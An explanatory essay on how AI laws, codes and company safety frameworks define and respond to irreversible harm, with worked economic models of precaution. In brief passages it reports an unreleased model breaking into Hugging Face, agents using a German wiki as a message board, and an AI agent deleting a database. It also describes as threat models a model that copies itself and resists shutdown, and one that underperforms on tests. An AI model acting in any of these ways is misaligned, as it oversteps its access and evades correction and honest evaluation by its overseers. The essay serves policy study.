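# How AI governance frameworks handle harms that cannot be reversed

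## What makes a harm irreversible, and which rules apply to AI

AI governance frameworks are the laws, codes, standards and company policies that set duties for people who develop or use artificial intelligence. Many of their tools work after something has gone wrong, when an authority investigates, a company corrects its system or a court awards damages. These remedies help more when the harm can be reversed. If a bank's AI system wrongly refuses a woman a loan and she complains, the bank can lend her the money a month later on the same terms, though the delay has probably caused her some worry. If a hospital's AI system wrongly sorts a patient into the low-priority group and he dies in the waiting room, the hospital can fix the fault and pay his family, but it cannot reverse his death.

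Measures taken after a harm can do much less when someone has died, so preventive tests, limits and approvals matter more.

### A working definition

A harm is irreversible when nobody can restore the earlier state, or provide an equally good substitute, soon enough to matter to the people harmed.

The definition includes these qualifications because "irreversible" alone could describe any loss. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can't get the afternoon back. In his narrower sense, developed with forests and the climate in mind, an effect is irreversible when restoring the earlier state is impossible, or at best extremely difficult, on a relevant timescale. The phrase "something that serves as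 well" accounts for replaceable things, such as a burnt banknote, which can't be recovered but can be replaced by another note that works just as well.

Sunstein notes that whether a harm is irreversible also depends on how one describes the loss. If the woman in the example lost only a loan, the bank's correction restored it. But if she wanted the money for a particular house, and the seller found another buyer in the meantime, the correction came too late to get her the house.

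How severe a harm is doesn't determine whether it can be reversed, though the two tend to go together and people often use "irreversible" as a stronger word for "severe". A company that loses $100 million to a faulty trading system is roughly back where it started if its insurer pays promptly. But if an AI tool wipes the only recording of someone's late mother, the loss is permanent, even though the recording had no market price. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) ranks eleven categories of harm by how hard they are to reverse. It puts environmental harm at the top, with extinction as an example, and treats most financial harm as recoverable through compensation, jobs or aid. Ranking whole categories is imprecise, though, because reversibility can vary within a category. Even in that paper, financial harm lasts longer where people face systemic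 exclusion.

In American courts, "irreparable" harm is serious harm that money damages alone cannot redress, according to Mondaq's *Irreparable Harm to the Irreparable Harm Standard*. Judges look for a threat of such harm when deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, an order that holds things in place until trial. On the article's argument, money that a business loses to an unlawful federal regulation counts as irreparable, because the business cannot recover damages from the government. Repayment would undo this loss completely, and only a legal rule prevents it.

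Some permanent changes harm nobody and need no policy to prevent them. Sunstein's example is the removal of a wisdom tooth. Another is an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) permanently deleting a folder of duplicate files.

Even with these related concepts set aside, there is no clear line between reversible and irreversible harms. Sunstein suggests placing harms on a continuum according to the cost of reversing them. People can restore a lost forest, for example, but sometimes only at a prohibitive cost. The time reversal takes also matters. If a hospital loses its patient records on Monday and recovers them all on Thursday, the recovery comes too late for a patient whose drug allergy a nurse needed to check on Tuesday.

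The definition is most open to dispute over who judges whether a remedy is enough. A company that pays compensation may sincerely believe it has provided something as good as what was lost. Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, gives a good reason to doubt this. People do not value a species, a friendship or a child in the way they value money, so even a generous payment can fail to replace what they lost. He adds that outsiders can perhaps never know whether a remedy has been enough. Under the working definition, the people harmed are the judges. This is hard to put into law, because legislators cannot interview victims in advance and tend to fall back on things they can count, such as deaths, injuries and dollars.

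### Five test cases

Whether an AI system's action causes irreversible harm depends partly on what people did beforehand. If an AI agent deletes a company's customer database and there is a backup from the night before, an engineer can restore it in an hour or two, and the company loses a day's entries. If there is no backup, staff may rebuild part of the data from emails and invoices over several months, but the rest is lost. A good deal of preventing irreversible harm therefore consists of making recovery possible in advance.

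A published intimate image is much harder to undo. A website can take down a fake nude of a schoolteacher within hours, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's phones, and her pupils have already seen it. She also cannot check that the last copy is gone. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the EU's main AI law, legislators wrote of "potentially serious lasting psychological and other harms" to victims. They responded with a ban that applies before the first image exists. It prohibits putting AI systems on the market if they are meant to produce such images without consent, or if they foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards.

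Model weights are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. When weights leak, the developer permanently loses the power to cut off access. That loss already harms the developer, but other people are harmed only if someone misuses the copy. Strictly, then, the leak is an irreversible loss of control, and the definition of irreversible harm applies to what people later do with the copy. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a state law on the most powerful models, draws a similar line. It counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. That threshold is awkward for prevention, because the developer has already lost control of the weights by the time anyone is hurt.

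Under the definition, losing an occupation can be irreversible for one person and reversible for another. A 58-year-old translator whose clients have all switched to AI spent thirty years becoming good at her work, and she doesn't have enough years left to become as good at something else. An economist might still call the harm recoverable, because a different job or an early pension could replace her income. A 26-year-old colleague who loses the same occupation in the same month may be fine by thirty. Treating the two cases differently seems right, though it makes a general rule about job losses harder to write.

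Finally, suppose that AI-generated posts persuade millions of people that a candidate for office has been arrested. Any of them can drop the belief after reading a correction, so the harm is largely reversible until the vote. After that, a correction comes too late to keep the wrong person from holding office for years. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public account of how it meets its legal duties, classes election interference as "harmful manipulation". OpenAI believes that monitoring after release may suit such risks better than testing a model before release. That may well be true given what tests can currently measure, but the monitoring has to detect a campaign early enough for someone to respond before the polls close.

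### The frameworks and their status in December 2026

The frameworks that bear on cases like these differ a great deal in legal force.

The EU AI Act is binding law for providers (developers who put a model or system on the EU market) and deployers (organisations that use one). Its rules apply in stages. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the original list of banned practices has applied since February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have applied since August 2025. Enforcement of both began in August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that developers whose general-purpose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The ban on systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material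 took effect on 2 December 2026.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit, policing and medical devices, do not apply yet. The original text would have applied most of them from August 2026. The European Union has moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were both running late. Providers may also keep selling a system that was already on the market by the relevant date without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly.

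The delay covers only the Act's third chapter, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), so most of the transparency rules went ahead on time. But the third chapter contains the risk management and human oversight requirements for high-risk systems. The bank's lending system and the hospital's triage system from the opening examples are both on the list of sensitive uses, so for another year the Act does not oblige their providers to meet those requirements.

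The European Commission published the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out one way for developers to meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

According to the preamble of the EU's 2026 amendment, the codes have limited legal effect and do not grant a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators would take adherence to the Code as showing compliance with the Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, had written that signatories would enjoy this presumption. Developers may still rely on the Code when they explain how they comply. Companies that decline to sign, as Meta announced it would, have the same underlying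 duties as signatories. They must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026 and applies to developers of the largest models. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

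New York's RAISE Act closely resembles the Californian law and has the same revenue threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, but the duties do not begin until 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The New York State Senate's text defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act does not give people harmed by a model a right to sue, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact.

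The AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, is not binding. Since 2023 it has given organisations a common method for finding, measuring and managing AI risks. Much of its influence comes from other documents that draw on it. OpenAI, for instance, lists it among the standards that inform its approach.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has published definitions of terms such as "AI incident" and "AI hazard" so that governments can collect comparable information. It has also published due diligence guidance meant to help companies that develop or use AI deal with adverse impacts early. Neither the definitions nor the guidance has legal force of its own.

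Developers' safety frameworks began as promises. A company describes which model abilities it would consider dangerous and what it will do if a model reaches them, and it can rewrite the document later. The two state laws make these promises somewhat more binding, because a large developer that breaks its published framework risks a penalty (in New York, from January). OpenAI now keeps two frameworks. It has designated the Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU Code, while the older Preparedness Framework also covers practices beyond what the law requires. California can therefore most readily enforce the promises in the document OpenAI wrote to meet legal minimums.

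### Four functions

Together, these frameworks call for four kinds of work: risk management, human oversight, incident reporting and remediation. Risk management means finding out what a model or system could do, deciding how much risk is acceptable, and adding safeguards until the remaining ("residual") risk is within that limit. Most of this happens before release. Terms vary between documents, but the OECD observes that "define", "identify", "map" and "scope" generally refer to the same broad set of actions. Human oversight is any arrangement that lets a person understand, approve, override or stop a system. Incident reporting means giving the facts of an incident, or in some frameworks a near miss, to an authority that can warn others. Remediation is any action taken afterwards for those harmed, whether restoring, correcting, deleting or paying.

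Risk management, human oversight, incident reporting and remediation are all useful to the company that had a good backup of its deleted database, and remediation may be nearly all it needs. Only risk management and human oversight could have helped the patient who died in the waiting room. An incident report might protect the next patient, and any payment would go to his family.

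## How the frameworks define irreversibility, and what the definition triggers

Most AI governance frameworks do not define irreversibility, and those that mention it use it for different purposes. In the EU AI Act, it helps determine whether a company has to report a failure. OpenAI uses it when choosing which dangerous abilities to test its models for. Under the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, it affects which problem a company should deal with first.

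### The AI Act's "serious and irreversible" disruption

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure", a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only the infrastructure clause requires irreversibility, so a serious disruption that can be reversed doesn't meet it.

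The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a disruption as a serious incident under the infrastructure clause only if it is both serious and irreversible. A disruption is serious if, for example, it might put someone's life or physical safety in imminent danger. Signs of irreversibility include infrastructure that has to be rebuilt, contaminated water, soil or air, a substation or rail junction that takes years to replace, a lost satellite, and essential records "that cannot be reliably restored or reconstructed". If a fault in a hospital's AI triage system caused it to lose its patient records on Monday, three days without allergy records would probably make the disruption serious. But if the hospital recovered every record by Thursday, the outage would not be a serious incident under this clause. It would be one if the backup failed and a month of test results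 were permanently lost.

The provider of the triage system may have to file a report anyway. The Act gives providers two days to report this kind of disruption, and the European Commission wants an initial report if the provider can't yet tell whether the disruption is irreversible. On Wednesday the engineers may well be unsure whether they will recover everything.

The health clause could also apply, since it has no irreversibility condition. The Commission's examples of serious harm to health include a temporary impairment of a bodily function and a longer stay in hospital. A fault that delays an operation and keeps a patient in hospital for four extra nights could therefore qualify. A three-day outage in a large hospital would almost certainly prolong somebody's stay, so the word "irreversible" excludes fewer hospital failures than it might seem to. The word matters more when a failure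 loses time and money but injures nobody. A container port that shuts for three days because of an AI fault would probably fall outside the definition, unless the cargo spoils.

Hospitals must also report incidents under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services, if the incidents have caused or could cause severe operational disruption, whether or not the disruption is reversible. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the Commission proposes that in sectors with equivalent reporting duties, AI Act reports should cover only violations of fundamental rights. Companies would report everything else under the sector's own rules. An authority would then learn of the three-day outage through NIS2. That is a sensible result, but it means the AI Act's irreversibility condition would matter in even fewer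 cases.

For property and the environment, the European Commission treats permanence as one factor in how serious the harm is. Officials assessing damaged property should consider whether the owner can restore it to its former state, and for environmental damage the Commission uses a list of factors from EU criminal law that includes reversibility. The same definition therefore makes irreversibility a requirement for harm to infrastructure, one factor for harm to property and the environment, and irrelevant for harm to health. There is no obvious principled reason for the difference.

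An incident that meets the definition triggers duties to report it, investigate it and take corrective action, all after the harm has occurred. Hennis (2026) explains in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. However, a parallel duty already binds developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

Article 7 of the Act makes reversibility a factor before any harm occurs, when the Commission considers adding a use of AI to the high-risk list. The Commission must weigh how easily people could correct or reverse the system's outcomes. Outcomes that damage health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible. Once a use is on the list, providers must have risk management and human oversight in place before they sell a system for it. But Article 7 binds the Commission, so it requires nothing of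 developers until the list changes.

### One of six characteristics in the EU Code

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, has a fuller definition. It describes a risk as "difficult or impossible to reverse" if it creates persistent changes that are permanent, or that take extraordinary effort, resources or time to remedy. This is close to Sunstein's narrower sense of irreversibility, in which restoration need only be extremely difficult.

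The phrase is one of six "contributing characteristics" in Appendix 1.2.2. The other five describe risks that grow with a model's capabilities, grow with its reach, materialise too fast for safeguards to keep up, set off further risks, or allow a few people or events to do disproportionate damage.

Developers use these characteristics when they decide which risks count as systemic. A developer first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then analyses the nature of each risk, using the six characteristics, and the risk's sources, such as the model's abilities and the tools it can use. For each risk it identifies as systemic based on this analysis, the developer has to write scenarios, estimate the risk, decide whether the risk is acceptable and add safeguards if it isn't.

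Irreversibility can therefore help put a risk on the list, and being listed has consequences. But the appendix sets no separate duty for irreversible risks. A developer follows the same procedure for every systemic risk it identifies, whether or not the risk is reversible.

A systemic risk must also have three "essential" characteristics. It must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. A risk that lacks any of these doesn't qualify, even if its harm is irreversible. Samwald and colleagues list non-consensual intimate images, like the schoolteacher's, among the examples that developers should draw on, and the harm they cause is very hard to reverse. But older and smaller models can also make these images, so a developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models and leave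 it out.

Signatories cannot make this kind of argument about the risks that the Code specifies in advance, because every signatory has to include them. These risks are: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

The Code's glossary also allows for harm that nobody can undo. A serious incident counts as "resolved" once the developer has taken corrective measures to rectify the harm, "if possible", and to deal with the related systemic risks. If a model contributes to someone's death, the developer can therefore still resolve the incident by dealing with those risks.

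### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI divides the most dangerous model abilities into those it tracks and those it only researches. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks an ability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the ability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
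3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021 and no frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

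A risk has to meet all five, so the test has this logical form:

tracked = plausible AND measurable AND severe AND net new AND (instantaneous OR irremediable)

The criteria are joined by "AND", so a harm must meet all of them, and an irremediable harm that OpenAI cannot measure does not qualify, however bad it would be. A harm also doesn't have to be irremediable, because an instantaneous harm satisfies the fifth criterion even if people can later repair all of it. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* summarised the framework's focus as "severe, novel, and irreversible harm", which is a little stronger than the criterion.

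The fifth criterion depends more on the time available to respond than on whether the damage lasts. Most deaths from an engineered virus may come months after its release, but they are already inevitable if no vaccine or treatment can arrive in time. A slower danger that leaves several years for an effective response would not meet the criterion. This is a reasonable way to choose what to prepare for in advance, since measures taken afterwards can still work against the slower danger.

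The measurability criterion is harder to defend for irreversible harms. An AI model that copied itself onto outside computers, acquired resources and resisted shutdown could be very hard to get back under control. Yet OpenAI places this ability, which it calls autonomous replication and adaptation, in a Research Category because it considers the threat models not mature enough. For Research Categories, the company promises to develop threat models, improve its measurements and publish summaries where feasible. It sets no capability threshold at which safeguards must be ready before release, though some of these abilities add safeguard requirements for a model that is already dangerous in a tracked area.

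In OpenAI's defence, a threshold is of little use if no test can show when a model has crossed it. But then people's protection depends on how good the tests are, and they may be worst for harms that have never happened. Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI says that if a model deliberately underperforms in tests, one response is to assume a conservative upper bound on what it can really do. A possible answer is for OpenAI to make a similar assumption about irremediable harms that it can't yet measure.

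The Preparedness Framework does not cover persuasion. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explained that it would handle such risks through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. So the company does not track the false story about a candidate's arrest under the five criteria. OpenAI (2026) covers harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework instead.

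The criteria may change. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and its upcoming model Astra appeared to be near the framework's highest level of cyber capability. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level.

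### Irremediability as part of severity in human rights frameworks

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to companies in every industry, including AI. They are not binding, but many governments and companies use them. Under Principle 14, what a company needs to do about human rights depends partly on how severe its impacts are. The official commentary measures severity by scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and "irremediable character".

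The UN human rights office defines irremediability as any limit on restoring people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before. This is close to the working definition of irreversible harm, since an equally good substitute counts as a remedy. Of the definitions here, it focuses most on victims. In the hospital outage, the AI Act's infrastructure clause concerns the hospital's records, which were restored on Thursday, while the Guiding Principles would require the company to consider the patient who received the wrong drug on Tuesday.

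Under Principle 24, a company that can't deal with everything at once should start with the most severe impacts, or with those "where delayed response would make them irremediable". The second criterion is useful because it applies to harms that people can still remedy. Suppose an image platform receives two complaints on the same morning. One user has lost access to a paid account, and another has found a faked nude of herself that eleven people have viewed. The platform can compensate the first user just as easily next week. It has perhaps a few hours to help the second before copies spread too widely for anyone to remove, so it should deal with her complaint first.

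The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has adapted this approach to AI in HUDERIA, its voluntary guidance for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors consider the scale, scope, reversibility and probability of each potential harm to decide which risks to address first and how.

Neither framework requires a harm to be irreversible before a company has to act. A grave but reversible harm to 10,000 people can still rank very high. The disadvantage is that a company can also rank an irreversible harm low because it affects few people.

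### NIST, the OECD and the American state laws

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework treats risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and the size of its consequences. Organisations then prioritise risks by impact, likelihood and available resources. Reversibility is not a separate factor, though an organisation can count permanence as part of impact.

The OECD's definitions include irreversibility, in almost the same words as the AI Act. As the European Commission quotes them, any disruption of critical infrastructure can be an "AI incident", but only a "serious and irreversible" one can be a "serious AI incident". The three-day hospital outage would be an ordinary incident. A government that follows the OECD can still record the outage and learn from it, whereas the AI Act has no reporting duty for incidents that aren't serious.

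California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk by casualties and property damage, without testing whether the harm can be reversed. SB 53 covers a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving certain dangerous kinds of model behaviour. The RAISE Act closely follows this definition.

Since death is irreversible, a law that counts deaths covers many of the worst irreversible harms without mentioning irreversibility, but it is less effective at covering permanent losses that kill nobody. If an AI agent erased a town's only register of births and marriages, the loss might be impossible to repair and still amount to far less than $1 billion in damage. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation GovAI, reports that California officials concluded that even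 the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

### The wording compared

| Instrument | Wording | Role | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(49)(b) | "Serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure | Necessary condition | Report, investigation and correction afterwards |
| AI Act, Article 7 | How easily people can correct or reverse an outcome | One factor among several | Commission may add a use to the high-risk list |
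| EU Code, Appendix 1.2.2 | "Difficult or impossible to reverse" | One of six contributing characteristics | Helps identify systemic risks; no separate duty |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | "Instantaneous or irremediable" | One of five necessary criteria, which either half satisfies | Testing, thresholds and safeguards for tracked risks |
| UN Guiding Principle 14 | "Irremediable character" | Part of severity | Affects how much a company should do |
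| UN Guiding Principle 24 | Harm that delay would make irremediable | Ground for priority | Company should act on it first |
| HUDERIA | Reversibility | Part of severity | Affects which risks come first |
| OECD definitions | "Serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure | Separates serious from ordinary incidents | Classification only |
| NIST framework | None | None | None |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | None; deaths, injuries and dollars | None | None |

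### Whether a separate criterion is arbitrary

One objection to making irreversibility a separate criterion is that officials would apply it arbitrarily. The European Commission treats a substation as permanently disabled if a replacement would take years. If the manufacturer quotes twenty months for a new transformer, regulators might disagree about whether the damage is irreversible. Companies also have an incentive to describe losses in ways that make them look recoverable. For example, a hospital's supplier would rather report that records were unavailable for three days than that a patient missed a chance to be treated.

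But severity needs just as much judgement. The European Commission acknowledges that the AI Act sets no threshold for when a disruption is serious. For property, it says the damage should, at a minimum, exceed 5% of the purchase price, but officials still have to weigh factors such as cultural significance and people's livelihoods.

Recent incidents have raised these problems. In September 2026, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems security incident, and noted that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require one. When OpenAI's agents used a dormant German wiki as a message board, Hennis had to judge whether this could count as serious harm to property, and thought it very unlikely.

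Fixed thresholds reduce the need for judgement, but they are also arbitrary, because a law that applies only from 51 deaths treats 50 deaths as a different kind of event.

Irreversibility may often be the easier of the two to check. An engineer can find out whether a backup exists, and a manufacturer can give a delivery date. A mistake matters most where irreversibility is a strict condition, as in the AI Act's infrastructure clause, because an official who wrongly calls a disruption reversible can remove the duty to report it. Under the UN Guiding Principles, the same mistake might lower a problem's priority, but the company would still have to address it.

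## The argument for acting before a harm is proven

Regulators usually restrict a product after someone has shown that it is dangerous. If the harm cannot be undone, that proof may come too late. The best-known response is the precautionary principle, which in its moderate form allows restrictions on the basis of a credible threat, before anyone has proved the harm.

The argument runs as follows:

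1. Nobody can undo some harms.
2. The evidence that a system causes such a harm may arrive only after the harm has happened.
3. A developer who waits can still release the system later, but a developer whose system has caused the harm cannot go back.
4. So a restriction can be worth its cost before anyone has proved the danger.

The argument supports waiting only if people would learn something useful in the meantime, and if the losses from waiting would be smaller than the harm it might prevent. Much of the disagreement about AI concerns these two conditions.

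Evidence of harm has often come late. In a guest article for Business & Finance, the economist Joshua Gans recalls Thomas Midgley Jr., who invented Freon, a chemical used in refrigerators, and a lead additive that made car engines more reliable. Both worked well, but Freon damaged the ozone layer and the additive caused lead poisoning, and governments eventually banned them. But Gans thinks fears about AI should rest on more than speculation before anyone pauses it.

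### Where the argument comes from

The usual reference for the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, though the idea probably began in German environmental law in the 1970s. Under Principle 15, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

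This principle rules out one excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't oblige a state to act on every suspicion, and the measures must still be cost-effective. It is broader than the infrastructure clause in the EU AI Act because it covers damage that is either serious or irreversible, whereas the clause requires both.

Economists had already worked out why waiting can be valuable. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody knows how much people will value it later. An owner who preserves the land can still build on it if she learns that it is worth little as wilderness, but once she builds, she can't get the wilderness back if it turns out to have been precious. The chance to learn therefore gives preservation extra value, which economists call option value. The French economist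 Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) explain that the original proofs of the irreversibility effect covered all-or-nothing choices and cases where benefits rise in proportion to the investment. Later economists argued that the effect often fails outside those cases. Narain and colleagues argue that it holds widely, and that the two real exceptions they discuss are probably unimportant in practice. They also show that the effect doesn't depend on disliking risk, because someone who cares only about average outcomes should still value the chance to learn.

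In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) argues that when regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. As with a financial option, they can pay too much for it.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has an AI tutor ready for schools, and consider the next two school years. Using the tutor would benefit society by €10 million a year. There is a 10% chance that the tutor is harmful because pupils who rely on it stop learning to write for themselves. A year of use would reveal the harm, and schools would then drop the tutor.

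Suppose first that the pupils catch up once the tutor is gone, so the harm lasts one year and costs 30. Releasing the tutor now is worth:

10 + (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 30) = 10 + 9 − 3 = 16

The 10 is the first year's benefit. The 9 is the expected benefit in the second year, when schools keep the tutor only if it is harmless, and the 3 is the expected harm. The developer could instead wait a year for a university to finish a study that will settle whether the tutor is harmful. Society would then get nothing in the first year and an expected 9 in the second, so releasing now is better.

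Now suppose that the pupils never catch up, and that the harm over their lives totals 150. Releasing now is worth:

10 + (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 150) = 10 + 9 − 15 = 4

That is still better than never releasing the tutor, which is worth 0. But waiting for the study is worth 9, as before, because the developer won't release the tutor if the study shows it is harmful.

If the developer learns nothing from the study, releasing now is again better than waiting. A year later, the developer faces the same 10% risk with only one year of benefit left, so releasing the tutor is worth 10 − 15 = −5. The best choice then is not to release it, so waiting is worth 0, less than releasing now. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes the general point that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the ignorance.

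| Choice | Harm ends after one year (30) | Permanent harm (150) |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 16 | 4 |
| Wait a year and learn | 9 | 9 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 7 | 0 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

In the permanent case, waiting gives up the first year's benefit of 10 but avoids an expected harm of 15, so waiting is better. But if the chance of harm were 5% instead of 10%, releasing now would be worth 12 and waiting only 9.5. Waiting is better only when the chance of harm is above about 6.7%, so even a permanent harm doesn't justify delay unless there is some evidence that it could happen.

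The value of waiting also depends on how reliably the study detects harmful tutors. If it would detect only half of them, waiting would be worth 2, because the developer might wait a year and then release a harmful tutor anyway. Waiting is better than immediate release only if the study detects at least 64% of harmful tutors.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, describes two common measures of option value. Quasi-option value, which comes from environmental economics, is what learning is worth to someone who waits. In the permanent case it is 9 − 0 = 9. The other measure, from the theory of business investment, compares waiting with the best choice for someone who must decide now or never. In the same case it is 9 − 4 = 5. Quasi-option value can be positive even when waiting is a mistake. When the harm lasts only a year, for example, the study is worth 2 to a developer who waits, but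 releasing now is still better by 7.

### Two economic models of AI adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI, whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors can't switch back. They set the damage proportional to the technology's productivity, assuming that a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

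Society learns simply because time passes. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. In simplified form, a sector should adopt the new technology when:

gain from using it now > μ × λ × η × loss if the sector is stuck with it

Here μ is the current estimate of the chance that a disaster will ever come, λ is the rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. Irreversibility is the only reason for caution in this model. If η is zero, the right-hand side is zero, and a sector should adopt the technology as soon as it is more productive than the old one.

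As an illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance of a disaster at 20% and assume it would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated risk falls from 20% to about 8%. In their model, the best adoption path starts slowly, then speeds up, and reaches full adoption in about 40 years. For comparison, ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch.

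Faster progress can justify slower adoption, because the potential damage also grows faster and a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. If output under the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth favours slower adoption only when the damage from a disaster exceeds what the technology produces; if the damage is smaller, it favours faster adoption.

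Without regulation, companies in the model adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be terrible for a democracy and still profitable for a social media platform. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing AI use more heavily in sectors where the damage to others is large and switching back is unlikely. A simpler policy is to keep AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough. They see their results as support for the EU AI Act's approach of regulating high-risk uses more strictly, provided that regulators update the rules as they learn.

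The exact numbers deserve little weight. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are, and the results are also very sensitive to the technology's growth rate. As that rate approaches the model's 4% discount rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero. This follows from assuming that benefits and damages both grow at the same rate forever, which is hard to believe of any real technology.

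Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, challenges the assumption that learning about harms comes with time alone. He calls that kind of learning "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where people discover a harm only by using the technology. In his two-period model, the chance of detecting a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so nobody learns about the harm if nobody adopts the technology.

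When people can reverse adoption, learning by doing favours adopting AI faster. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 per period and may cause a harm of 30 per period, with no discounting of the future. A planner who couldn't learn would adopt it only if the chance of harm were below one in three, but a planner who learns from use should adopt it if the chance is below one in two. At a 40% chance of harm, for example, she expects to lose 2 in the first period. But there is a 60% chance that AI proves harmless and brings 10 in the second period, so she expects to gain 4 overall.

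When adoption is irreversible, how widely a planner adopts AI depends on her initial estimate of the chance of harm. With the same figures, a planner who can't learn more about the harm would adopt AI everywhere if she put that chance at 30%, but nowhere if she put it at 35%. If she can learn by doing, she should adopt it in about 58% of the economy at the lower estimate and about 46% at the higher one.

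| How people learn | Effect of learning on reversible adoption | Effect of learning on irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a moderate pessimist |
| In the lab, over time | None | Slower for an optimist, none for a pessimist |

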